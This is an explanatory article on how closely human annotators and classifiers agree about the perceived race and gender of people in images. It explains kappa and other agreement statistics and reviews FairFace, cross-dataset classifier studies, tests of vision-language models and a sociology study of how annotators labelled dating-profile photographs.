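# Agreement between human annotators and classifiers on the perceived race and gender of people in images

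## Perceived race and gender, and how agreement is measured

AI systems learn from large collections of photographs, and some of them generate new pictures of people. Both the collections and the generated pictures show some groups far more often than others. An audit measures the difference by counting the people in a set of pictures who appear to be, for example, women, Black or Latino. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, did this for part of Google's Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million captioned pictures from the web. Of the people they counted, 63.6% appeared to be men and 62.5% White.

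Percentages like these are based on labels, and the auditor has to decide who supplies them. An auditor can rarely reach the subjects of web photographs, and a generated picture has no subject to ask. Garcia and colleagues hired online workers, three for each of 35,347 people. Labelling everyone this way is impractical for LAION-400M, a web collection of 400 million pictures with captions. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found almost 200 million usable images of individual people in the collection. They used software to label all of them and had two human annotators label 648 pictures as a check. How far an auditor can trust the resulting counts depends on how closely the software agrees with the annotators and how closely the annotators agree with one another.

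### What a race or gender label can mean

If ten strangers looked at a photograph of a person with light brown skin, eight might choose "Latino" and "man", even though the person identifies as Black and non-binary. Someone else might rate the person's skin as Type 4 on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types ordered from lightest to darkest.

These answers can all be correct because they answer different questions. "Latino" and "man" are the person's perceived race and gender, which viewers assign from appearance. "Black" and "non-binary" are how the person self-identifies. Type 4 describes a physical trait, not a race.

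Roth (2016), in *The multiple dimensions of race*, distinguishes racial identity, self-classification, observed race, reflected race (the race a person believes others see), phenotype and ancestry. She argues that researchers who call all of these "race" are comparing correlated but distinct variables, and that the choice among them can change what a study finds about inequality. According to *Capturing Complexity in the United States* (2012), self-identification reflects personal history, ancestry and socialization, while classification by other people draws largely on appearance, which is all an annotator can see in a photograph.

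Schumann, Ricco and colleagues had annotators relabel 100,000 photographs from Google's Open Images collection for *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021). The annotators judged whether each person's presentation was "predominantly feminine" or "predominantly masculine". The researchers did not include "non-binary" as a label because nobody can tell a person's gender identity from an image.

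Skin tone carries different information from race, although it seems more objective. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) measured skin colour across the race groups in *FairFace*, their dataset of 108,501 face pictures, and found that it did not help distinguish East Asian from White faces. One person's skin tone also changes with lighting and over time. Researchers still sometimes confuse skin tone with race. *Skin Deep* (2023), which examined how dataset papers annotate skin tone, found four that used race words as values on their skin tone scales, including one with a category called "Asian-skin".

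Race lists are also inconsistent. FairFace uses seven categories: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Many researchers treat Latino as an ethnicity, meaning a shared culture, but Kärkkäinen and Joo count it as a race because they think people can judge it from a face. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that such a list mixes race with ethnicity, but they use it so that their labels match earlier work. Most image audits record perceived race using a similar list, though researchers disagree about which meaning of race should be the reference.

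### How a picture gets its label

Usually, a program first finds the people in an image and draws a box around each one. Garcia and colleagues kept boxes larger than 5,000 pixels, then removed by hand those that held no person, several people, or something other than a photograph. For gender and race, they showed workers only the crop, the part of the image inside the box, so that the surroundings could not influence their answers.

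Each annotator then chooses from a fixed list, and a majority rule turns several answers into one label. With three annotators, two matching answers are enough. When all three answers differed, Garcia and colleagues labeled the person "disagreement", while Kärkkäinen and Joo sent the face to three new workers and discarded it if they did not agree either. Discarding the most disputed faces tends to raise the agreement later measured on the dataset, both between people and between people and software.

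Many lists also let annotators abstain, by choosing "unsure" in Garcia and colleagues' list or "unknown" in Schumann and colleagues' list. Schumann and colleagues told annotators to choose "unknown" when the image held too little information, though clothing or hair could be enough to choose another label when the face was hidden. Abstentions complicate the agreement statistics. If "unsure" is treated as a category, two annotators who both choose it count as agreeing. Dropping those images instead excludes many of the difficult ones.

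Software that assigns such labels is called a classifier, and classifiers can produce labels in quite different ways. The FairFace classifier learned from faces that workers had already labelled. A detector first cuts out the face. A neural network then turns the pixels into one score per category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label. During training, a program compares the scores with the workers' labels and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the workers' category scores higher next time. The trained network therefore predicts how those workers would have labelled a face.

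Such a network assigns a category to every face, however blurred, unless its builders let it abstain by adding an "unclear" category or setting a minimum score. Girrbach and colleagues used an "unclear" category and also tried a minimum score. They noticed that the minimum score raised the proportion of White-appearing people among the remaining labels, so abstention can affect some groups more than others.

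A vision-language model learns from pictures and text together, and it can label race or gender without training on race or gender labels. CLIP, the best-known early example, converts pictures and phrases into long lists of numbers, all the same length. Its training brings the lists for matching pictures and captions close together. To label gender, the auditor compares the picture with "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man" and chooses the phrase whose list is closer to the picture's. The method works with any phrase. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of comparison to measure how near 220 face photographs lay to 150 statements about jobs and other labour. Newer vision-language models write text, so the auditor supplies a picture, a question and the permitted answers, and uses the reply as the label.

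Girrbach and colleagues combined these approaches. Three text-writing models each chose a race category, or "unclear", for crops from LAION-400M. The researchers trained a further classifier on the crops for which all three gave the same answer, then used it to label the whole collection. On test pictures it had not seen, this classifier matched the three models' race label 87.4% of the time. Because the labels came from models, and the test set contained only pictures on which those models had been unanimous, the 87.4% does not measure agreement with people. The researchers measured that separately on the 648 hand-labelled pictures.

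### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of pictures to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand and usually too generous, because some matches would occur anyway. Two people who flipped coins instead of looking would match about half the time, as Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, point out. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the matches that chance would produce and rescales what is left:

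kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means the annotators agreed less often than that. The agreement expected by chance is the sum, over all categories, of the share of pictures the first annotator put in that category times the share the second annotator put in it.

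Suppose two annotators, A and B, sort 100 pictures into women and men, with this result:

| | B: woman | B: man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: woman | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| A: man | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They match on 90 of the 100 pictures, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each uses the two labels equally often, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

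Now suppose they sort another 100 pictures, nearly all of people who look White to them:

| | B: White | B: Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: White | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| A: Black | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The annotators again match on 90 pictures, but chance agreement is now 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.87, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. Two people who labeled 93 pictures "White" and 7 "Black" at random would be expected to match on about 87, three fewer than these annotators.

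Statisticians call this a paradox of kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, trace the name to two articles that Feinstein and Cicchetti published in 1990. The 2014 paper also gives its own tables in which 90% raw agreement yields a kappa of −0.05, 0.44 or 0.74. But the 0.23 here also reflects real disagreement over which people looked Black. At least one annotator chose "Black" for 12 pictures, and both chose it for only 2 of them. An auditor who wants to know how many Black people appear in the set could not detect this problem from the 90% raw agreement.

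Calculating agreement separately for each label reveals the problem. One of the supplements to kappa that Kowalska and colleagues describe does this by doubling the number of pictures to which both annotators gave a label, then dividing by the total number of times the two of them used it. This gives 90% for both labels in the first table, but 95% for "White" and 29% for "Black" in the second.

Real data can behave in the same way. In a veterinary example from Kowalska and colleagues, two examiners judged the left eyes of 60 dogs as acceptable for breeding or not, and agreed on 53, or 88%. Kappa was 0.18, because 52 of the 53 matches were "yes". When the researchers rearranged the matches into 27 "yes" and 26 "no" and kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

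If one annotator gives every picture the same label, observed agreement equals chance agreement and kappa is exactly 0, however often the two sets of labels match. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harms from AI, reports a kappa of 0.000 for this reason. It also reports raw agreement and Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently. But AC1 does not settle the matter, because its values for the two constructed tables above, 0.80 and 0.89, make the White-and-Black labels look like the better set.

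Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, while Fleiss's kappa works for any fixed number per picture by comparing them in pairs. With three annotators, a picture scores 1 if all agree, one third if only two do, and 0 if all differ. The observed agreement is the average score over all pictures, and the agreement expected by chance depends on how often the annotators as a group used each category. In the larger part of Garcia and colleagues' data, all three workers agreed on race for 50.9% of the people, and exactly two agreed for another 39.2%, so about 64% of pairs agreed. About 39% would have agreed by chance, mainly because such a large share of the labels were "White", and Fleiss's kappa was 0.41. For gender, all three workers agreed on 92.5% of the people, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.89.

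Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) explains that alpha works for any number of annotators, can be calculated when labels are missing and also applies to ordered scales. On a skin tone scale, alpha can treat Type 2 against Type 3 as a small disagreement and Type 1 against Type 6 as a large one, while Fleiss's kappa counts both equally. For unordered categories with no missing labels, alpha and Fleiss's kappa are almost the same. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio think that weighted coefficients like alpha may suit many labelling tasks better, but add that these coefficients' values are even harder to interpret.

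### Why figures from different image sets cannot be ranked

The two human annotators who checked Girrbach and colleagues' race labels agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.654, compared with 0.41 for Garcia and colleagues' workers. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling, though better judgement or clearer instructions might also explain it. They chose their 648 pictures so that each category assigned by their classifier was well represented, whereas Garcia and colleagues took people more or less as they appeared on the web, and most of those people were White.

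If Garcia and colleagues' workers had still matched on 64% of pairs but had used the eight race categories on their list equally often, chance agreement would have been 12.5% and kappa about 0.59, closing most of the gap. This is a rough estimate, because a different mix of faces would also have raised or lowered the share of pairs that matched. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* notes that the whole family of coefficients, including Fleiss's, comes out higher when annotators use all categories about equally often.

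Agreement also depends on the number of categories. Garcia and colleagues' workers rated skin on the six Fitzpatrick types with a kappa of 0.24, which rose to 0.59 when the researchers merged the same ratings into "lighter" and "darker". Nearly three quarters of the workers came from the United States, and Garcia and colleagues suspect that similar backgrounds helped them agree on race.

Many papers translate kappa into words such as "fair", "moderate" or "almost perfect", often on a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, and their own score of 0.18 is "slight" on that scale but "poor" on two others. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures for language data, recommends interpreting a score in relation to the task and the data. For race labels, that means knowing at least the raw agreement and the share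 of each category.

Comparisons of agreement are more reliable when the pictures and the list of categories stay the same. For example, Girrbach and colleagues' classifier agreed with their human annotators at an average kappa of 0.638, and the annotators agreed with each other at 0.654 on the same 648 pictures. However, the classifier answered "unclear" more often than the annotators did, so the share of answers in each category differed slightly.

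### Reliability and validity

A high kappa does not show that the labels are right. Kowalska and colleagues warn that two examiners can reach a high kappa by making the same errors. Social scientists distinguish reliability ("can it be repeated?") from validity ("is it right?"). Jacobs and Wallach (2019), who quote these two questions in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the distinction into the study of fairness in computer systems.

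Labelling is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Two annotators independently labelling the same person Latino would be evidence of reliability, as would one annotator giving that person the same label in March and again in June.

Labels are valid if they measure what the auditor uses them to measure. For example, the label "Latino" may be valid as a record of how a person looks to strangers but not as a record of the race that person would report.

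Some statisticians, such as Shankar and Bangdiwala, use the words more narrowly. They define reliability as agreement between two raters, and validity as agreement between a rater and a gold standard, a set of labels that everyone accepts as correct. Under these definitions, a classifier's score against human labels measures validity only if those labels qualify as a gold standard.

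## FairFace: crowd labels, a second crowd and a classifier

Kärkkäinen and Joo called the majority answers of FairFace's online workers "ground-truth". Other researchers have since scored classifiers by how often the classifiers' answers match FairFace's labels, although a classifier also helped to produce those labels.

### How the faces got their labels

Most of the pictures come from YFCC-100M, a public collection of Flickr photographs, and some from Twitter and online newspapers. Kärkkäinen and Joo ran a face detector over the Flickr photographs and had workers label 7,125 randomly chosen faces. They used these labels to estimate the racial mix of each country's pictures, then adjusted how many pictures they took from each country so that White faces would not dominate. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped sampling from the United States and Europe.

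The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Three of them labelled each face under the two-out-of-three rule described earlier, and three other workers labelled any face that got three different answers. In their 2019 preprint, Kärkkäinen and Joo wrote that workers were to "verify" the race of each face, which could mean accepting or rejecting a proposed label. The 2021 version uses "annotate" instead, and a rule for three different answers makes sense only if workers chose from the full list.

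Kärkkäinen and Joo thought the resulting labels were still noisy. They trained a model on them, ran it over the same dataset and rechecked by hand the faces where its prediction differed from the workers' label. According to the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the dataset's curators did the rechecking rather than the crowdworkers.

So a classifier helped make the "human" labels. People made each decision, but the model's predictions determined which decisions were rechecked. If the workers and the model made the same mistake, it was not rechecked. Because only faces on which the label and the model differed were rechecked, the process could raise the dataset's agreement with the model but not lower it. In describing the procedure, Kärkkäinen and Joo do not say how many faces they discarded, rechecked or relabelled, or how often the workers agreed, so the size of this effect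 is unknown.

The FairFace paper names the annotators' subjectivity as a potential drawback. It also reports that, with the list of races reduced to four, a network trained on FairFace matched the dataset's label for 93.7% of White faces and 75.4% of non-White faces.

### A second crowd labels the same faces

Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, had new workers label 1,000 random faces from FairFace's validation set, which is held out from training. They were studying whether generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, produce faces with the same racial mix as the training pictures, and they needed a reliable way to count faces by race.

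The new workers also came from Mechanical Turk. Three workers answered each question, choosing among "Black", "white", "Non-Black or Non-white" and "Cannot Determine". The third option covered the other five FairFace categories. Maluleke and colleagues hid ten pictures with obvious answers in each batch and showed each of them twice. They kept a worker's responses only if at least eight of the ten answers were right and at least eight were the same both times. They did not collect the workers' own race, gender or other characteristics.

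The second crowd's labels matched FairFace's on 76% of the faces. Confusion was lowest between Black and white, so Maluleke and colleagues restricted much of their later analysis to those two categories.

They also trained a classifier to label 110,000 generated faces. It was a ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, trained on FairFace's training pictures and some generated ones. It assigned each face one of three labels, "Black", "white" or neither, with no option to abstain. Its accuracy was 84%.

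According to the paper's supplement, Maluleke and colleagues got the 84% by scoring the classifier on the same 1,000 faces, with FairFace's labels as the correct answers. The 76% and the 84% therefore use the same pictures and reference labels. The main text doesn't make this clear. It gives the 84% while arguing that the classifier is "a reasonable proxy" for the workers' annotations, so a reader could easily take the figure as agreement with the second crowd.

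The paper reports agreement between the classifier and the second crowd as a grid of category-by-category percentages, without an overall score. The two known figures put overall agreement between 60% and 92%, because the crowd and the classifier must both have matched FairFace on at least 60% of the faces and must have differed from each other on at least 8%.

Both scores also look higher than they should because five of FairFace's seven categories count as "neither". If the seven categories were equal in size, answering "neither" for every picture would match about 71% of the labels. If both sets of labels had those proportions, chance agreement would be about 55%, and kappa would be about 0.47 for the second crowd and 0.64 for the classifier. These figures are estimates because FairFace is only approximately balanced and the second crowd had a fourth option.

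### Why the classifier came closer than the people

Maluleke and colleagues write that the classifier "outperforms the human annotations". They suggest that the annotators' subjective bias, or the subjective nature of judging race from a face, could explain this.

Subjectivity could produce such a gap even if the classifier were no better at judging race than people are. Suppose that 80% of trios of workers would call a face white and 20% would call it neither. FairFace's label is the answer of one trio. A second trio would match it with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, while a classifier that always answered "white" for such a face would match it 80% of the time. The classifier learned from tens of thousands of labels, so the chance variation between trios largely cancelled out in training, but the second crowd's answers still contain such variation.

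A rival explanation is that the classifier had learned FairFace's conventions. Its training and test labels came from the same procedure, with the same list of races, the same rule for discarding faces and the same model-guided recheck. The second crowd had not been trained on FairFace's labels and chose from a different list. For example, FairFace counts Latino as a race, so a worker with its seven options might call a light-skinned face "Latino". A worker who could choose only "Black", "white" or neither might reasonably call the same face "white". Maluleke and colleagues would then record a mismatch, even if the two workers saw the face the same way.

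The option to abstain may have widened the gap further. "Cannot Determine" can never match a FairFace label, and the paper does not state whether the 76% includes such answers. In a separate task with generated faces, workers abstained on 2.8% of the quarter that looked best and 41.1% of the quarter that looked worst. FairFace accepts faces as small as 50 by 50 pixels, so some of its real photographs may have been similarly hard to label.

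If conventions matter, a classifier trained on another dataset should match FairFace's labels less often. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, ran this comparison. They took FairFace and three other face datasets, known as BFW, LAOFIW and RFW, and reduced all four to the categories Black, White, Asian and South Asian. They trained a ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same family, on 80% of the faces in each dataset. Then they measured how often each network matched the labels of each dataset, in per cent:

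| Trained on | BFW labels | FairFace labels | LAOFIW labels | RFW labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3 | 64.1 | 71.4 | 81.1 |
| FairFace | 77.9 | 85.7 | 78.2 | 87.0 |
| LAOFIW | 83.0 | 64.4 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| RFW | 89.5 | 74.8 | 78.1 | 93.0 |

The network trained on FairFace matched 85.7% of FairFace's labels, 11 to 22 points more than the networks trained on other datasets. The RFW network did very well on RFW and BFW but matched only 74.8% of FairFace's labels. The datasets' labels still had a good deal in common, as the FairFace network matched RFW's labels slightly more often than FairFace's own.

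Unfamiliar faces might also cause the drop. BFW has 20,000 pictures but only 800 different people, so it contains little of the variety in FairFace. Khan and Fu tested this by training a separate network on each third of each dataset. If small or unvaried training sets were the main problem, networks trained on thirds of the same dataset should disagree with one another at least as much as the networks trained on the four complete datasets. For three of the four datasets, they disagreed less. On FairFace's faces, for example, the three RFW networks agreed at a Fleiss's kappa of 0.689, compared with 0.549 for the four networks trained on complete datasets. The exception was LAOFIW, whose three networks, trained on about 3,300 pictures each, reached only 0.485.

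Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow conflicting rules about race. Their comparison is somewhat biased toward that conclusion, because one of the four complete-dataset networks had been trained on most of the faces it labelled, while the networks trained on thirds of a dataset were trained only on faces from other datasets. Three networks trained on parts of one dataset may also agree on an unfamiliar face because they share the same weaknesses.

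Learned conventions are therefore a likely part of the eight-point gap that Maluleke and colleagues found, and they explain it at least as well as subjectivity does. How much each contributed is unclear because the two studies used different category lists. If new workers relabeled the same 1,000 faces with FairFace's original instructions and all seven options, and their agreement with the original labels rose to about 84%, conventions would be the better explanation. Until someone runs this test, "outperforms" is too strong a word. The classifier came closer than the second crowd to the labels it was trained to reproduce, and it might have done worse if scored against the second crowd's labels.

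### Which categories were consistent

To find out where the datasets differ, Khan and Fu treated the four networks as annotators and calculated Fleiss's kappa separately for the faces that each dataset's annotators had put in each category. Averaged over the datasets, agreement was highest for Black faces (0.78), followed by Asian (0.73), South Asian (0.65) and White (0.62). Individual values ranged from 0.44, for faces labelled White in FairFace, to 0.90, for faces labelled Black in RFW.

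These values are useful for comparing groups, which is mostly how Khan and Fu use them, but they may not be comparable with kappas from other studies. When almost all the faces in a group get the same label, the kappa paradox should produce low scores, but a sample of 27 Icelandic faces scored 0.94. Unless the networks consistently split those faces between two races, Khan and Fu probably did not calculate chance agreement in the usual way and may have set it at one in four.

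Kärkkäinen and Joo's own network matched the White category best, yet White was the least consistent category across datasets. A network can learn one dataset's boundary for "White", but another dataset may use a different one. The boundary also depends on which other categories are available. The classifier of Maluleke and colleagues did worse on white faces than on the rest and tended to put them under "neither", a category that included Latino and Middle Eastern faces.

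BFW and RFW have several photographs of each person, so Khan and Fu could check whether disagreement came from awkward pictures or from particular people. For each person, they calculated the share of all predictions that went to the most common label. If someone's 25 photographs received 100 predictions and 90 of them were White, that person scored 0.9. Every category included many people with high scores and many with low ones. The networks disagreed repeatedly about certain people across different photographs, and did so more often for those labelled White or South Asian than for those labelled Black.

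Among people whom the datasets label White, the networks were most likely to agree about those who were blond. Khan and Fu state this in a figure caption without a count, so the size of the effect is unclear. They note that blond hair is uncommon outside northern Europe, which makes it a strong cue for "White". They see the finding as one sign that the categories rest partly on stereotypes.

They looked for more evidence with a small set of 298 faces from eight ethnic groups, two from each region that the four race names suggest. They gathered the pictures by hand from lists of public figures, ethnic festivals and travel photography. Agreement among the networks was as follows:

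| Region | More consistent group | Kappa | Less consistent group | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian | 0.89 | Ethiopian | 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic | 0.94 | Sardinian | 0.49 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean | 0.96 | Filipino | 0.47 |
| South Asia | Bengali | 0.70 | Balochi | 0.35 |

Khan and Fu argue that "Black" is so consistent because all four datasets contain a narrow range of Black faces, not because Black people are easier to identify. Most of the African diaspora in the United States has roots in West or Central Africa, so if the datasets lean towards American pictures, they would contain few East Africans, which would explain the lower agreement on Ethiopian faces. With only 27 to 49 faces per group and such varied sources, the exact values deserve little weight, but the differences are large. They also illustrate how agreement can be high for a bad reason, since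 four networks that have all learned the same narrow version of a category will give the same label to everyone who fits it.

### Vision-language models on the same labels

These results are dated. Khan and Fu published theirs in 2021 and Maluleke and colleagues in 2022, and both used ResNets, a design from 2015. An auditor today can use a vision-language model instead, as Girrbach and colleagues did for LAION-400M. Such models do not learn their categories from FairFace alone, if they were trained on it at all, so their errors may be quite different.

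*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) tested nine vision-language models on FairFace. Three generate their answers from left to right, as is usual. The other six are diffusion models, which start with every position in the answer blank and fill them in over several rounds. All nine have roughly seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so larger models may do better. The test used 1,988 validation faces, 142 for each combination of race and gender. For race, the models had to pick one of the seven FairFace categories from a lettered list.

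With some background visible around the face, the models matched FairFace's gender label for 94% to 97% of the pictures. They matched its race label for 24% to 69%, compared with 14% expected from guessing. InternVL2.5, a left-to-right model, scored highest on race, and Dream-VL, the best of the diffusion models, scored within about one percentage point of it.

A tight crop around the face made some models match the gender label more often for one gender than the other. The diffusion model MMaDA matched the label for 92% of the men but only 69% of the women. LaViDa-Dream, also a diffusion model, matched it for 83% of the men and 97% of the women. With the looser crop, MMaDA's gap almost disappeared and LaViDa-Dream's shrank to six points.

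Faces labelled Latino or Southeast Asian caused the most trouble. With the tight crop, MMaDA did not match a single label in either group. For four of the models, Atabuzzaman and Thomas list the two categories that each chose most often:

| Model | Faces labelled Latino | Faces labelled Southeast Asian |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | White 37%, Latino 24% | East Asian 73%, Middle Eastern 14% |
| LaViDa-Dream | East Asian 63%, Black 19% | East Asian 84%, Middle Eastern 6% |
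| LaViDa-LLaDA | Indian 37%, White 24% | East Asian 42%, Indian 32% |
| MMaDA | Indian 35%, White 26% | White 33%, Indian 30% |

Atabuzzaman and Thomas accept that both groups overlap visually with their neighbours, and that a score on FairFace measures agreement with perceived race, not identity. But they deny that ambiguous labels can explain failures on this scale. If the labels were the cause, they argue, the models should err in the same direction, but each model has its own pattern of errors.

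This argument is partly sound, because all the models were given the same faces and scored against the same labels, so the differences between them must come from the models. The two LaViDa models share a training procedure and the component that processes images, and differ in their underlying language model, yet they assigned most Latino faces to different categories.

Ambiguity may still play a part. If a face could pass for White, Indian or Middle Eastern, each model could default to a different label, which would produce this kind of scatter. The directions of error also diverge less than Atabuzzaman and Thomas claim. They describe LaViDa-LLaDA as labelling both groups Indian and White, but their table shows East Asian as its most common answer for Southeast Asian faces. Three of the four models gave that answer most often, which would be expected if East Asian and Southeast Asian faces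 are hard to tell apart.

The five models with the highest race scores all scored lowest on the same three groups under both crops, namely Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian. This also suggests a shared cause, which could be ambiguous labels or training data with too few examples of those groups.

Errors on groups that are less open to dispute are better evidence of bias in the models, because ambiguity can hardly explain them. With the tight crop, MMaDA matched only 7% of the East Asian labels, while seven of the other eight models matched at least 77%. LaViDa-Dream answered "East Asian" for 40% of the Indian faces, 44% of the Middle Eastern faces and 34% of the White faces.

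The order of the options may have contributed to the race results. The protocol lists East Asian first, Indian second, Black third and White fourth, with Latino and Southeast Asian at the end, and does not mention shuffling. A model that tends to pick early options when uncertain would produce roughly the pattern in the table. When Atabuzzaman and Thomas reversed the options in a separate test with birds and dogs, accuracy usually changed by three points or less, but sometimes by as much as nine. The same test showed that most of the diffusion models tend to pick longer answers when uncertain. That tendency cannot have caused the race results, because "Latino Hispanic" and "Southeast Asian" are among the longest names on the list.

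Background made a large difference too. With the looser crop, LaViDa-LLaDA matched the labels of 23% of Southeast Asian faces, up from 1%, and LLaVA-1.5 matched those of 52% of Latino faces, up from 24%. One possible reason is that Kärkkäinen and Joo chose countries to balance the races when they collected the pictures, so the surroundings may give clues to a person's label that the face does not. Khan and Fu similarly point out that annotators can use clothing and setting to decide on a race, whereas a network is given only the cropped face.

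Atabuzzaman and Thomas did not give the same task to people. Without a human score for the same crops and the same seven options, we can't tell how many of the mismatches come from ambiguous faces and how many from biased models. If human annotators also spread the Latino faces across several categories while agreeing on the East Asian ones, much of the models' difficulty with Latino faces would come from the category itself.

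## Dating photographs: how observers' own race and gender affect their labels

Human annotators also find Latino people harder to label than Black or White people. In *Shades of Race*, Feliciano (2016) had students guess the race of 4,676 people from the photographs in their Match.com dating profiles. She could compare the students' labels with the daters' self-identification and, because she knew who had labelled each profile, test whether the labels varied with the annotators' own race and gender.

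### How the students labelled the profiles

Feliciano's team collected the profiles between April and June 2011 from people who lived within 50 miles of Los Angeles, Chicago, Atlanta or New York and were looking for a partner of the opposite sex. Match.com let daters tick any number of race categories, and the study covered those who ticked Black, White or Latino, alone or in combination. Because the team sampled by race, the three main groups are similar in size. Another 724 people ticked more than one category.

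The annotators, usually called coders or observers in sociology, were 29 undergraduates (24 women and five men) at one university in Southern California. Each labelled 300 to 1,700 profiles, and at least seven students labelled each profile. The students could choose White, Asian, Latino, Black, "other" or "don't know". The instructions explained that "other" included multiracial people and asked students who chose it to write in the race or races they saw.

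The students were told to look only at the photographs, but they could also see the rest of the profile, including the dater's stated race. Feliciano believes they mostly followed the instruction, because they worked quickly, but she can't rule out that they sometimes read the profiles. Doing so would have made their labels match the daters' self-identification more often. The photographs also showed clothing and hairstyles that daters had chosen to present themselves, so the students had more information than a tightly cropped face would provide.

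Feliciano gave a profile a majority label if at least 60% of its annotators chose the same category. With seven answers, this takes five. She put the rest in a "mixed" group. Her main findings stayed the same under a 75% rule, which takes six answers out of seven.

### Agreement by self-identified group

The table gives the average percentage of annotators who chose each label. "Other" here includes Asian and multiracial labels.

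| Dater's self-identification | Daters | White | Black | Latino | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White only | 1,458 | 92 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Black only | 1,336 | 0 | 97 | 2 | 1 |
| Latino only | 1,158 | 11 | 5 | 80 | 3 |
| Black and White | 42 | 14 | 67 | 15 | 4 |
| Black and Latino | 102 | 0 | 77 | 18 | 5 |
| Latino and White | 213 | 36 | 2 | 58 | 5 |
| Black and other categories | 221 | 9 | 72 | 12 | 7 |
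| White and other categories, not Black | 93 | 57 | 3 | 25 | 15 |
| Other combinations | 53 | 12 | 11 | 62 | 15 |

Each row adds up to about 100%, so the calculation appears to leave out the "don't know" answers, which tends to raise agreement.

These percentages show how often annotators matched the daters' self-identification, not how often they matched one another. Feliciano does not report a kappa, but her averages and standard deviations allow an estimate. Averaging the squared shares over all the profiles, and assuming seven annotators for each, gives agreement between about 96% of annotator pairs for Black daters, 89% for White daters and 77% for Latino daters. For the whole sample, the estimates are agreement between about 85% of pairs and a Fleiss's kappa of about 0.78.

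That score is much higher than the 0.41 for Garcia and colleagues' workers, but the sample makes a high score more likely because it divides almost evenly among three groups and includes nobody who identified only as Asian, Indian or Middle Eastern. The ranking of the groups is more informative than the score, and other work partly supports it. In *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics* (Edgar, Daneshvari and colleagues, 2011), at least two observers judged each of 1,919 orthodontic patient records, and agreement was also high on African and European Americans.

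The students hardly ever agreed that someone was multiracial. At least 60% of annotators chose "other" for only three profiles, although 724 daters had ticked several categories. Of the daters who identified as both Black and White, 57% received the majority label "Black", 2% "White" and 5% "Latino", and 36% fell into the mixed group. Of those who identified as Latino and White, 48% were labelled "Latino", 22% "White" and 30% mixed. Nearly all the mixed results came from annotators choosing different labels, not agreeing on a multiracial one. An audit that relied on these majority labels would find almost no multiracial people, because most would appear under a single race and the rest would look like labelling errors.

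Skin colour was the strongest cue. The students rated it from 1 to 10 by comparing each dater with drawings of hands, and Feliciano estimated its effect while holding other features constant. Compared with light skin, dark skin raised the chance of a "Black" majority label by 76 percentage points, and medium skin raised the chance of a "Latino" label by 24 points. Full lips and braided or kinky hair had smaller effects, and nose shape had almost none. A dater who identified as White had a 0.63 predicted chance of being labelled White if her skin was medium, compared with over 0.90 in a model without skin colour.

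These estimates are partly circular, because the same students judged both race and skin. Earlier research suggests that a student who thought a person looked Black may have rated the person's skin darker for that reason. Still, Feliciano found that the links between features and labels did not change with the annotators. The students seem to have used the same cues, so any differences between them would come from where they drew the boundaries between categories.

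### What changed with the annotators' gender

For each profile, Feliciano calculated the percentage of annotators who were women and the percentage who belonged to each race, rather than comparing individual students' answers. She then used a regression to estimate how the majority label changed with these percentages, controlling for the daters' features, their self-identification and the quality of the photographs.

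The predicted chance of a "White" label was 0.18 if all the annotators were men and 0.34 if all were women. The chance of a "Latino" label was 0.45 with all men and 0.20 with all women. The chance of a "Black" label hardly changed. Taken literally, these figures mean an all-male panel would label about half as many people White as an all-female panel would, and more than twice as many Latino.

No profile had an all-male panel, because each had at least seven annotators and the study had only five men. The average panel was 83% women, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the predictions lie roughly on a straight line, moving from a panel with 73% women to one with 93% would raise the share of "White" labels by about three points and lower the share of "Latino" labels by about five. These smaller differences better reflect what happened in the study.

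Even these results depend on only five men, of whom two were Asian, two were Latino and one was Black. All seven White students were women, so although the regression adjusts for race, it cannot show how White men would have labelled the photographs. If one or two of the men labelled many profiles and happened to choose "Latino" readily, their habit would also appear as a gender effect in the regression, and adding more profiles would not solve this problem.

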